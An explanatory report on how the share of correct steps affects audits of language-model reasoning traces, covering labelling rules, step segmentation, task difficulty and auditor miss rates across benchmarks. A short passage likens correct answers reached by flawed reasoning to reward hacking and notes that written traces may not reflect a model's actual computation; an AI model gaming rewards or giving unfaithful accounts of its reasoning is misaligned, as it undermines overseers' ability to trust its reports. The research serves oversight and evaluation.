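# How the Share of Correct Steps Affects Audits of Language-Model Reasoning

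## What a step-by-step audit of model reasoning is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. This text is a reasoning trace (much of the literature calls it a "chain of thought"), and developers have models produce it mainly because it improves the answers. In a step-by-step audit, an auditor, which may be a person, another language model or a program, decides whether to flag each step in the trace as an error or let it pass.

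The value of these verdicts depends partly on the auditor and partly on the traces. If nearly all the steps in a set of traces are correct, an auditor that approves every step will be right nearly every time. The share of steps that are correct is the base rate of correct steps. It varies with the difficulty of the task, how researchers divide traces into steps, and the rule they use for calling a step wrong. The last two are conventions, and changing them can change the base rate substantially even if the model and the auditor stay the same.

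### Why the final answer is not enough

Checking the final answer takes much less work than checking the reasoning, at least when there is an answer key, but models fairly often reach right answers by wrong reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a genuine error, and an auditor that looks only at conclusions would pass all 24. (The count is somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of them.) In mathematics, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had experts read solutions that ended in the right answer. The share with a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on one olympiad-level set. Those solutions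 came from Qwen and Llama models that newer systems have long since overtaken, so the exact rates probably do not hold today.

*Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of a right answer reached through faulty steps. A model has to apply a list of scoring rules to a patient's notes. In the flawed trace, it uses the wrong measurement for the first rule, skips the second, and never checks the units for the third, but still arrives at the right score. Training that rewards right answers would reinforce this trace.

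Some tasks have no final answer to check. The standard case is a mathematical proof, whose correctness depends on whether every step follows from the ones before (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026, *LeanPRM*). Researchers have also proposed reading models' traces for safety, as one layer of oversight. Yeadon and colleagues compare a correct answer with a hidden error in its reasoning to reward hacking, where a model produces an acceptable output by a process nobody wanted.

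An audit of the trace checks only the text. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cautions that written traces may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision. A clean audit therefore supports the written argument but is weaker evidence about the computation behind it.

### The auditors

Human experts usually supply the reference labels, the verdicts that researchers take as true when they score other auditors. Experts work slowly. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trained mathematicians spent over 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps from 200 solutions to competition problems, or about 16 minutes a step including reviews. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics, but even they became hesitant when they did not know how to solve the problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Experts also disagree with one another,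 more so on hard problems.

The cheap substitute is a critic, a general language model prompted to judge the steps. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial chapter, describes a simple version. The prompt contains a question, the first few steps of an answer, and a request to judge whether the latest step is correct. The program then reads the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". On a four-step word problem about cookies, in which every step is correct, the probabilities were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. Turning these probabilities into verdicts requires a threshold, the amount of evidence of error at which the auditor flags a step. An auditor that flags anything below 0.5 passes all four steps, while one that flags anything below 0.6 raises two false alarms (flags on correct steps). Many critics instead write a judgement with an explanation, but they also vary in how readily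 they flag steps.

A process reward model is a model trained to score individual reasoning steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built an influential early one at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the model learned to predict, at the end of each step, the probability that the step was correct. Multiplying these probabilities gave a score for the whole solution. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether the final result is correct. When each model picked the best of 100 candidate solutions to recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process model's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%, though the two had rather different training sets. Human labels at this scale are expensive, so later developers looked for synthetic ones. Pandit and colleagues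 object that process reward models measure only whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer, which is a weaker property than correctness.

Formal and rule-based checkers apply fixed tests. Leng and colleagues trained a model to write its traces in a code-like format, naming each type of step with its inputs and outputs, so that a short query can test, for example, whether the trace evaluates every rule it has listed. On the rule-based medical tasks, 14% of traces failed that test, and their answers were right 21% of the time, against 47% for traces that passed. On the formula-based tasks, 49% of traces failed a check of the written arithmetic, but their answers were right about as often as the rest (84% against 83%). A failed check may or may not predict a wrong answer, even when the flaw in the text is real.

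The strictest checker in use is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that mechanically verifies proofs written in a formal language. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each proof step in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean, then used Lean's result on the formal version to label the prose. Lean checks the formal version exactly, but that version can fail even when the prose is sound. Before the final filtering, the team had a strong language model re-read a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The team then discarded all failures of the kinds that mostly reflected the formalisation, though some sound steps labelled incorrect probably remain. The language model may have missed some errors, but this evidence suggests that the pipeline's "correct" labels are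 more reliable than its "incorrect" ones.

### Cutting a trace into steps

All of these auditors need to know where one step ends and the next begins, but text has no natural boundaries between steps. The simplest solution is to have the model mark them. Yeadon and colleagues asked for numbered steps, and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line. For simple Boolean and arithmetic expressions, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used regular expressions (text patterns) to split the traces after they were generated.

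Messier text is harder to split into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into many fragments, while others wrote long paragraphs with several inferences in each. They removed all the line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded solutions whose final answer had changed. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to split reasoning traces about audio recordings.

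The base rate depends on how much reasoning each step contains. Suppose a model makes four inferences and one is wrong. If each inference counts as a step, the base rate is 75%. If a single paragraph containing all four counts as one step, that step is wrong and the base rate is zero, even though the reasoning is the same. Comparing base rates across datasets therefore requires some care, even when the tasks look alike.

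### Three rules for labelling steps

Once the reasoning has been divided into steps, an auditor still has to decide how to judge the steps that follow a mistake. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a model computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, then does valid algebra with the 2. Researchers have taken three main approaches to deciding whether the later steps are correct.

The first approach is to mark only the first error and leave later steps unjudged. Zheng and colleagues do this because they consider the correctness of later steps ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues also trained their process reward model on labels only up to the first incorrect step, partly to limit the work for human labellers, since finding the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is incorrect.

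The second rule marks every step and counts a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues use it because competition graders give full marks only to a solution that is right throughout. They explicitly reject "error carried forward", the school practice of deducting marks for an error only once. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label every step after the first failure incorrect, even if it doesn't depend on the failed step.

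Under the third rule, a later step is correct if it follows validly from what comes before it, even if that is false. Ought applies this rule by asking in its prompt whether the step is correct "assuming that the previous steps are correct". *BioPRM* (2026), which covers biology laboratory protocols, similarly does not treat an unchanged later step as wrong just because of an earlier error.

An invented example shows the difference. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and 6 boxes of 20 pens. It gives away 48 of these items and shares the rest equally among its classes, four in each of two year groups. How many items does each class get? The right answer is 30. A model writes the eight steps below and makes a mistake in the second, where 14 × 12 should be 168.

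| Step | First error only | Wrong if built on an error | Correct if it follows validly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The school has 14 × 12 pencils. | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. 14 × 12 = 160. | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3. It has 6 × 20 = 120 pens. | no label | correct | correct |
| 4. Together that makes 160 + 120 = 280 items. | no label | wrong | correct |
| 5. After giving 48 away, it has 280 − 48 = 232. | no label | wrong | correct |
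| 6. There are 2 × 4 = 8 classes. | no label | correct | correct |
| 7. Each class's share is 232 ÷ 8 = 29. | no label | wrong | correct |
| 8. The answer is 29. | no label | wrong | correct |
| Base rate of correct steps | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |

The same text has a base rate of 37.5% or 87.5%, depending on the rule. Under the stricter version in *LeanPRM*, steps 3 and 6 also become wrong, although they have nothing to do with pencils, and the base rate falls to 12.5%. The first-error rule leaves six of the eight steps unlabeled, so the base rate is 87.5% if those steps are counted as correct and 50% if they are dropped.

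The rule also changes what counts as a good audit. Flagging step 4 is correct under the second rule but a false alarm under the third. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their trained auditors on PRMBench, a benchmark that marks only the erroneous steps as incorrect. Its usual score would have penalised every model for following their instruction to mark everything after the first error, so they scored the models on locating the first error instead.

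My own preference would be for datasets to record enough to support both counts, and 

at least one method does. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to the earlier steps that it needs as premises. They then separate native errors, which are wrong in themselves, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps with a false premise. In the school example step 2 is a native error and steps 4, 5, 7 and 8 are accumulation errors, so one can read off the base rate under either rule. The links also seem to help the auditor: showing language models only the premises of each step raised their accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points.

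Some datasets fit none of the three rules. Zhao and colleagues count a later step as wrong if it makes a new error, adopts an old one as a factual premise, or extends a mistaken line of reasoning. They don't count other locally valid steps as wrong. Under this mixed rule, 41% of their 23,497 steps are wrong. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and supplies one in which any incorrect step makes the final answer incorrect. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it excludes the cases that motivate audits, in which wrong reasoning leads to a right answer.

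Audits also differ in what they count as an error. Models often try an approach and drop it, or make a mistake and then correct it. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an abandoned approach as an error, but they do count a false claim made while exploring it. Under the instructions in *InT* (2026), an error counts only if the trace does not later correct or dispute it. If the model in the example had written "wait, 14 × 12 is 168" in step 3, its trace would contain an error under the first standard but not the second. Audits also differ on claims that lack sufficient support. Pandit and colleagues give these no credit, while Yeadon and colleagues accept plausible ones.

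### Counting the verdicts

Once the steps are labeled, researchers can compare the labels with the auditor's verdicts. For example, an auditor might check 100 steps, of which 95 are correct and 5 are wrong, and flag 3 of the wrong steps and 4 of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 3 errors caught | 2 misses | 5 |
| Correct steps | 4 false alarms | 91 rightly passed | 95 |
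| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of errors that the auditor did not flag, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it flagged, here 4 of 95, or about 4%. A reader who relies on the audit may care more about the false omission rate, which is the share of passed steps that are wrong, here 2 of 93, or about 2%. The auditor's accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that are right, here 94%.

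An auditor that approves every step would be right about all 95 correct steps and miss all 5 wrong ones. Its accuracy would be 95%, one point higher than the previous auditor's, and its miss rate would be 100%. This always-pass auditor is the natural baseline for any accuracy figure, and its accuracy equals the base rate. In the school example, it scores 87.5% if valid steps count as correct and 37.5% if inherited errors count as wrong.

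Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker critics in their tests marked almost every step correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discouraged this in training. For a proof containing an error, the step part of their reward is the share of correct steps the auditor passes times the share of wrong steps it flags, so an auditor that passes every step earns zero for that part.

The same table works for whole traces, where a flag means that the trace contains an error somewhere. The step and trace counts can differ for the same audit. If an auditor passes step 2 of the school example, which contains the slip, and flags step 7, it has correctly flagged the trace but missed the slip. Yeadon and colleagues therefore report separately how often an auditor names the right step.

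### Which verdict is the "positive"

Statisticians call the thing a test looks for the "positive". In an audit, one would expect the positive to be an error, and Yeadon and colleagues and *BioPRM* use the word this way. Many papers on step-checking instead call a correct step the positive. In Pandit and colleagues' paper, for example, the true positive rate is accuracy on correct steps, and the true negative rate is accuracy on wrong ones. A reader who takes the true positive rate in these papers to be the share of errors caught will see a number close to 100% for an auditor that catches almost nothing.

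From here on, a positive is an error that the auditor flags, and a false negative is an error that it misses. Figures from papers with the opposite convention convert as follows.

| Where a correct step is the positive | Meaning | Where an error is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | share of correct steps passed | 1 − false-alarm rate |
| True negative rate | share of errors caught | 1 − miss rate |
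| False positive | a wrong step that the auditor passed | miss (false negative) |
| False negative | a correct step that the auditor flagged | false alarm (false positive) |
| Precision | share of passed steps that are correct | 1 − false omission rate |

Such a paper would report a true positive rate of about 96% and a true negative rate of 60% for the auditor that caught three out of five errors, and rates of 100% and 0% for the always-pass auditor. Lightman and colleagues use "false positives" in a related sense, for solutions that reach the correct answer with incorrect reasoning and so pass a final-answer check. This report calls those misses.

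## How the share of correct steps changes with task complexity

The base rate of correct steps depends on how complex the tasks are. A task can be complex because it takes many steps, because the steps are difficult, or because it is open-ended, like a proof in which every claim needs a justification. These properties tend to occur together. Olympiad problems, for example, usually need longer and cleverer solutions. But each property affects the base rate differently, and the effect of length is the easiest to work out.

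### How errors add up with length

Suppose a model that has made no mistakes so far gets its next step right with probability p. Then it gets all n steps of a trace right with probability pⁿ. This holds even if the steps depend on each other, as long as p is the same at every step.

The table gives the results for p = 0.99. The base rates assume that the model keeps making new mistakes at the same 1% rate after its first one.

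| Steps in the trace | Error-free traces | New mistakes per trace | Base rate if valid later steps count as correct | Base rate if everything after the first error counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 | 99% | 94.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5 | 99% | 78.2% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 2 | 99% | 42.9% |

In the last column, step k counts as correct only if the first k steps are all correct. The base rate is therefore the average of p, p², …, pⁿ, which equals p(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p)).

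The share of valid steps can thus stay at 99% while the share of sound traces falls to about one in seven. To make half of the 200-step traces sound, the model would have to cut its error rate from 1% per step to about 0.35%. The labelling rule also matters far more in long traces. The two base rates in the table differ by 4 points at 10 steps and by 56 points at 200. (If labellers stop at the first error and researchers drop the unjudged steps, the base rate over a large set of traces is 99% at any length.)

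Easy steps raise the share of correct steps further without making solutions any more likely to be sound. Suppose a solution has ten hard steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The share of correct steps is 90%, and the chance that the solution is sound is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the model adds 40 steps that it never gets wrong, such as restating the question or copying down an earlier result, the share rises to 98%, but the chance of a sound solution is still 35%.

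Error rates vary from problem to problem, so pⁿ underestimates the share of sound traces when p is an average. If a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average step accuracy is 99%, but 51% of its 200-step traces are sound, rather than the 13% given by pⁿ. Models also sometimes correct their own errors, which raises the share of sound traces if the labelling rule doesn't count corrected errors. The formula is still useful for comparison, because a large departure from it suggests that something other than length is affecting the share of sound traces.

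### Olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues measured the share of correct steps on hard, mostly open-ended problems. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to each write one exam-style proof per problem, divided into steps, without web search or code. After the team removed degenerate outputs and solutions with a few long, dense steps, 200 solutions remained, with 1,860 steps in total, or about nine each. Annotators marked 1,080 of the steps correct, a base rate of 58%.

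This figure is low partly because the labelling rule counts a step derived from a mistake as wrong. Open-ended tasks also add ways to fail. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 set up a proof by cases but considered only one case, and the annotators marked the step as incomplete. Such a proof fails even if everything it says about that case is true.

Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest shares of correct steps, and GPT-5 led Gemini by more in fully correct solutions than in correct steps. The share of correct steps is therefore a poor guide to how often a model produces a sound proof, even among models working on the same problems.

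The Claude figures don't fit a constant error rate. At a constant rate, the model would have to make a mistake in about one of every four steps to produce so few sound solutions of around nine steps. If every step after the first mistake counted as wrong, only about 28% of its steps would be correct, but the actual share is over 50%. Probably some later steps did not depend on the mistake, and the first mistake tended to come after several correct steps.

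### Position in the solution

The position of the errors supports the second of those explanations. All three models tended to begin correctly and go wrong after a few steps, with most errors in the middle of the solution. One likely reason is that the opening steps of a proof often just fix notation or restate the problem. However, Pandit and colleagues counted wrong steps at each position, and fewer solutions reach the later positions, so a low count near the end would not mean that late steps are less likely to be wrong.

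A large proportion of the first errors that Zheng and colleagues marked came early. They were concentrated in the first four steps on the two easier problem sets, and in roughly the second to the sixth on the two harder ones. But first errors tend to come early even if every step is equally risky, because a step can contain the first error only if every step before it was correct. If each step of an eight-step solution had a 10% chance of error, 60% of first errors would fall in the first four steps. To find out whether errors are more likely at some positions, one would have to divide the number of first errors at each position by the number of traces that reached it without an error.

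### Harder problems of similar length

Zheng and colleagues' dataset, ProcessBench, allows a better comparison across difficulty because it uses the same kind of annotation for problems from four sources. Its units are whole solutions, so it has no direct count of correct steps. Among solutions with a right final answer, which are the most informative, the share with a wrong step rises steeply with difficulty.

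| Source of problems | Mean steps in error-free solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.1 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 99.3% |
| MATH (competition) | 6.0 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 95.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 7.4 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 90.6% |

The last column is a rough estimate of step accuracy, found by solving the pⁿ formula for p using the length of the solutions and the share that were sound. By this estimate, over 90% of steps are correct even on Omni-MATH, where more than half of the right answers come from flawed solutions.

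Solution length explains little of the rise in errors among solutions with correct answers. If GSM8K's error rate of 0.7% per step had held on Omni-MATH, only about 5% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers would have contained an error. Omni-MATH solutions are also slightly shorter than OlympiadBench ones, yet those with correct answers contain errors considerably more often. The implied error rate per step is more than ten times as high on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, so the steps themselves must be getting harder.

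The estimate probably makes the models look more accurate than they are, because it leaves out every solution with a wrong answer, and nearly all of those contain an error. Including them would not show how often the models normally make errors either, because Zheng and colleagues chose to sample equal numbers of right and wrong answers. That choice partly determines the share of all their solutions that contain an error (52% on GSM8K, 76% on Omni-MATH).

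Two further features of the dataset could distort the comparison. The set of models varied slightly between problem sources, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because every model's solutions contained more hidden errors on the harder problems. The team also discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions eventually labelled correct and 48% of those labelled erroneous. Flawed solutions were therefore probably more likely to be discarded, and their true shares may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

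### Longer problems of the same kind

A more direct way to study length is to generate problems of a chosen length. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school word problems. In one example, the model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh has from facts about manatees and their organs. Each sentence of the trace works out one quantity. iGSM records which other quantities each one depends on, so a program can check every step.

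A valid trace must use only quantities it has already defined, feed the right ones into each step, get the arithmetic right, and end at the quantity in the question. A step that uses the number of manatees where it should use the number of salivary glands fails even if both numbers are 21.

The team trained a small, 124-million-parameter model on problems of up to 15 operations paired with flawless traces. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each length.

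| Operations | Right answers | Right answer and valid trace | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

This decline is much too steep to be explained by a constant error rate per operation. At the rate implied by the 15-operation results, about 97% of the 23-operation problems would have had a right answer and a valid trace. The actual figure was 40%, which implies an error rate per operation more than 30 times as high. A likely cause is unfamiliarity, since the model had never seen a problem with more than 15 operations in training. Training it for twice as long did not help. Because length and unfamiliarity increase together in this experiment, it can't show how longer problems would affect a model trained on them.

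Luck may also account for some of the right answers with invalid traces. All the arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts), and a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. A model that always answered zero would therefore be right on about 15% of problems. As genuine solutions become rarer, lucky answers make up a larger share of the right answers.

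How often a model's reasoning is sound depends on its training as well as on task complexity, and models that perform equally well can differ completely in this respect. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which they had scrambled roughly the first tenth of the sentences into a meaningless block. It answered about as many problems correctly as the original model at every length tested, but none of its traces passed the check. A third model, trained on traces from unrelated problems, also produced no valid traces. It still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen.

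These models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to frontier systems is unwarranted. But the experiment does show that a model's error rate per step can change sharply with problem length, so a p measured on short problems may be badly wrong for longer ones.

### Which kinds of step go wrong

The iGSM model's failures were also concentrated in two kinds of error. At 23 operations, the model gave 750 right answers with invalid traces. In 377 of these traces a step used the wrong inputs, and another 352 did not parse. None of the invalid traces behind right answers at 15, 20 or 23 operations failed on arithmetic.

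Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar split line by line. The task was a kind of cryptarithm, a puzzle in which symbols stand for digits, and the solver had to work out both the digits and the arithmetic operation from a few worked equations. A conventional program that tries possibilities and backtracks when they fail can answer about 71% of these puzzles. Patel wrote out the program's search as reasoning traces and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Across eleven trace designs, the model never answered more than 7% of the puzzles correctly.

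Patel then audited 100 transcripts totaling 7,566 lines, checking each line for correct copying of symbols, correct arithmetic, and a verdict that followed from its own numbers. In the most common type of elimination line, the model tests possible digits and then decides whether to drop a candidate. In the 390 lines of this type, the arithmetic was always right, but the verdict was right only 34.9% of the time. In two other types of elimination line, the arithmetic was right 100% and 97% of the time, and the verdicts were right 16.5% and 51% of the time, respectively. In one line, the model was looking for a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded that nothing matched.

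The base rate of correct steps in such lines depends almost entirely on how one divides them into steps. If each of the 390 lines is a single step, 34.9% of steps are correct. If the arithmetic and the verdict are separate steps, the figure is about 67%. The line with the 6 × 4 mistake lists at least six products. If every line had six and each counted as a step, the base rate would be about 91%, but the verdicts, which determine where the search goes next, would be no more accurate.

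This case is extreme because the model had learned to write sentences that look like verdicts without learning how to reach a verdict. The problem was milder on a puzzle that the same base model handled better. The puzzle requires inferring a rule that transforms one string of eight bits into another by combining up to three shifted or rotated copies of the first. The model answered 88% of problems correctly when the rule used one copy, 76% with two and 50% with three. When Patel traced 28 wrong output bits back through the reasoning, most came from slips in choosing the rule, and none came from miscopying or bad arithmetic.

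Patel also varied the difficulty of the cryptarithms without changing the puzzles. Giving the model the code in advance removed the need to search and raised its accuracy from 3% to 57%. Giving it half the code barely helped. This suggests that the search, rather than the arithmetic, made the puzzles so hard.

If larger models behave the same way, their errors on harder tasks will occur mostly in steps that choose or rule out an option, while routine steps will remain almost always correct. The overall share of correct steps would then fall more slowly than the share of correct decision steps. The evidence comes from models trained on artificial tasks, so it is suggestive at best for general-purpose models.

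### Comparisons that mix several things

Few of these figures differ only in the complexity of the task. The table shows what else changes in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Models | Labelling rule | Step size | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: easier and harder sources | slightly different | same | standardised by one language model | solution length |
| Puduppully and colleagues: 15 and 23 operations | same | same | same | only the longer problems go beyond the training range |
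| Patel: arithmetic and verdicts | same | separate test for each | parts of the same line | none within a line type |
| Pandit and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues | different | different | different | share of open-ended problems |

Pandit and colleagues found 58% of steps correct, while the estimate for Omni-MATH is 91%. Much of this difference may come from the labelling rule rather than from harder problems. If a model gets each new step right 89% of the time in a nine-step solution, and every step after the first error counts as wrong, 58% of steps will be labelled correct on average. Pandit and colleagues used a somewhat milder rule, which doesn't penalize later steps for a mistake they don't depend on, so a model would need slightly less than 89% accuracy on each new step to reach 58%. Even so, the two datasets look much closer in per-step accuracy than in their shares of correct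 steps.

The effect of open-endedness is even harder to isolate. Pandit and colleagues count 78.5% of their own samples as open-ended, compared with 10.3% of those in ProcessBench, but the two sets also differ in models, problems and grading standards. A cleaner test would give the same models proof problems and numerical problems of matched difficulty and grade both by the same rule.

Comparisons with other datasets are also unreliable. In the audio traces that Zhao and colleagues labelled, 59% of steps are correct, almost the same as in the olympiad proofs, but the tasks, models and labelling rules have little in common, so the match is surely a coincidence. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, 16% of right answers came from reasoning that contained an error, far below the 52% on Omni-MATH, but the models were newer and the labelling rule was more lenient towards unsupported claims.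 The lower figure is therefore not evidence that errors become rarer on harder questions, though it may partly reflect better models.

Most of the traces are also short. Fewer than one in ten ProcessBench solutions have 15 or more steps, and the iGSM problems stop at 23 operations. Patel's transcripts average about 76 audited lines, but they come from a model that almost always failed. The figures for 50 and 200 steps at the start of this section are therefore calculated from an assumed error rate, and the iGSM results cast doubt on whether such a rate stays constant as traces get longer.

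### Whether most steps are correct at any difficulty

In the first version of *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (April 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues claimed that language models get most reasoning steps right "regardless of benchmark difficulty". They removed the claim from the later text, but it is still worth testing, because if it were true, an auditor could assume much the same share of correct steps at any difficulty.

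Ling and colleagues base their argument on CRAFT, a method that combines several traces for the same problem. A model first writes the candidate traces. CRAFT removes steps whose vocabulary differs too much from that of the other traces, turns each trace into a graph of steps and logical links, and keeps the links that occur in at least 30% of the traces. The model then writes a new trace by following the combined graph. On OlympiadBench, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano from 49% to 73%, and o4-mini improved by about as much. Accuracy on GSM8K, which is much easier, was 96% and 98%. Ling and colleagues reasoned that if most steps had been wrong, combining the traces would have amplified the errors and lowered accuracy.

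Without labels on the steps, an improvement in final answers can't show how many of the original steps were correct, because combining traces can work whenever correct steps agree with one another more than wrong steps do. Suppose that at a crucial point four traces out of ten take the right step and the other six make six different mistakes. Most of the steps at that point are wrong, but only the right one passes a 30% threshold. The gains may also have other sources. Removing the graph from the method reduced GPT-5.4-nano's 25-point gain on OlympiadBench by only 6 points, while removing the final rewriting reduced it by 21.

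Agreement can also make a wrong step look correct. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that on hard problems many traces may share the same wrong reasoning, which combining them would reinforce. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which describes another method of merging traces into a graph, includes an example from a medical question about a newborn with a defect in the abdominal wall. The method's final result was correct, and its conclusion named the right condition, gastroschisis. But one step, which six of the traces stated, called the defect an omphalocele, a different condition.

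The labelled data give the claim some support if "majority" only means more than half. Even on olympiad proofs, under a strict rule, 58% of steps were correct. But the data suggest that the share falls as problems get harder, since the implied error rate per step in ProcessBench rises from under 1% on grade-school problems to about 9% on Omni-MATH. A majority overall also does not guarantee a majority among the steps that matter most. On Patel's most common elimination lines, nearly two in three verdicts were wrong.

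## Why auditors miss more errors on harder reasoning

Auditors tend to catch a smaller share of errors on hard problems than on easy ones. The clearest evidence comes from Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad-level proofs in which 58% of steps are correct. At least three things could explain the gap. The auditor may lack the skill to follow the argument. The errors may be subtler, because stronger models wrote the solutions. Or the auditor may judge the reasoning by its conclusion instead of checking it.

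### Olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 auditors on these proofs: 23 general language models prompted as critics and six process reward models. The critics' prompt contained the problem, the numbered steps, and the same strict labelling rule that the human annotators used, but no official solution. The critics gave a verdict on every step. The table shows ten of the auditors.

| Auditor | Type | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps passed |
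|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | critic | 78.7% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | critic | 78.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | critic | 67.3% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | critic | 61.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | critic | 43.7% | 97.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | process reward model | 25.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 22.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | critic | 14.1% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | critic | 13.2% | 84.4% |
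| Llama-3.3-70B | critic | 10.1% | 98.4% |

The 23 critics differed mainly in how many errors they caught. They caught between 10% and 79% of wrong steps and passed between 84% and 98% of correct ones. Weaker critics caught fewer errors and passed slightly more correct steps, and GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B behaved almost like an auditor that passes every step.

The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 16% of correct steps and 13% of wrong ones, so its flags were no help in finding errors. Skywork-PRM-7B did worse, flagging nearly half of the correct steps and a quarter of the wrong ones.

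Errors in these proofs come in runs, because every step built on a mistake also counts as wrong. An auditor that misses the first error will usually accept the steps that follow from it, so one oversight can count as several misses. Counting whole solutions instead of steps avoids this problem but ranks the auditors in much the same order. GPT-5 flagged 94% of the flawed solutions, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 16% for Llama-3.3-70B.

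Pandit and colleagues also read some verdicts from Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance critic that caught 37% of the wrong steps. It repeatedly accepted claims that the proof had only partly justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true for all inputs. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

All of these auditors date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably catch more errors. The ranking is more likely to last than the individual figures.

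### The same auditors on easier problems

Some auditors that did badly on Hard2Verify had done well on Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench. ProcessBench scores an auditor by the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step and the share of clean solutions that it marks as correct. This score is low if either share is low. On this measure, Pandit and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5.

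The two models failed in different ways. Llama passed 98% of the clean proofs but named the first wrong step in only 2 of 158 flawed ones. The process reward model flagged 78% of the flawed proofs, but its first flag fell on the first wrong step in only 28% of them, and it also flagged 44% of the clean proofs. The reward model's low score reflects misplaced flags and false alarms as well as missed errors.

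Pandit and colleagues describe scores under 50 as worse than random guessing, which is too harsh for a task that requires identifying the exact step. An auditor that picked one of nine steps at random would be right far less than half the time.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall comes from harder problems, because Hard2Verify's problems are more open-ended, stronger models wrote its solutions, and its annotators marked a step wrong if it lacked enough support. This marking rule matters especially for process reward models, because a proof step can head in the right direction and still be unjustified.

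### Longer thinking and majority votes

If auditors miss errors because they read too quickly, more computation should help. Pandit and colleagues added computation in two ways, first by letting the auditor reason for longer before giving its verdicts. They scored each auditor by the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps it caught and the share of correct steps it passed. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by 12% of its starting value.

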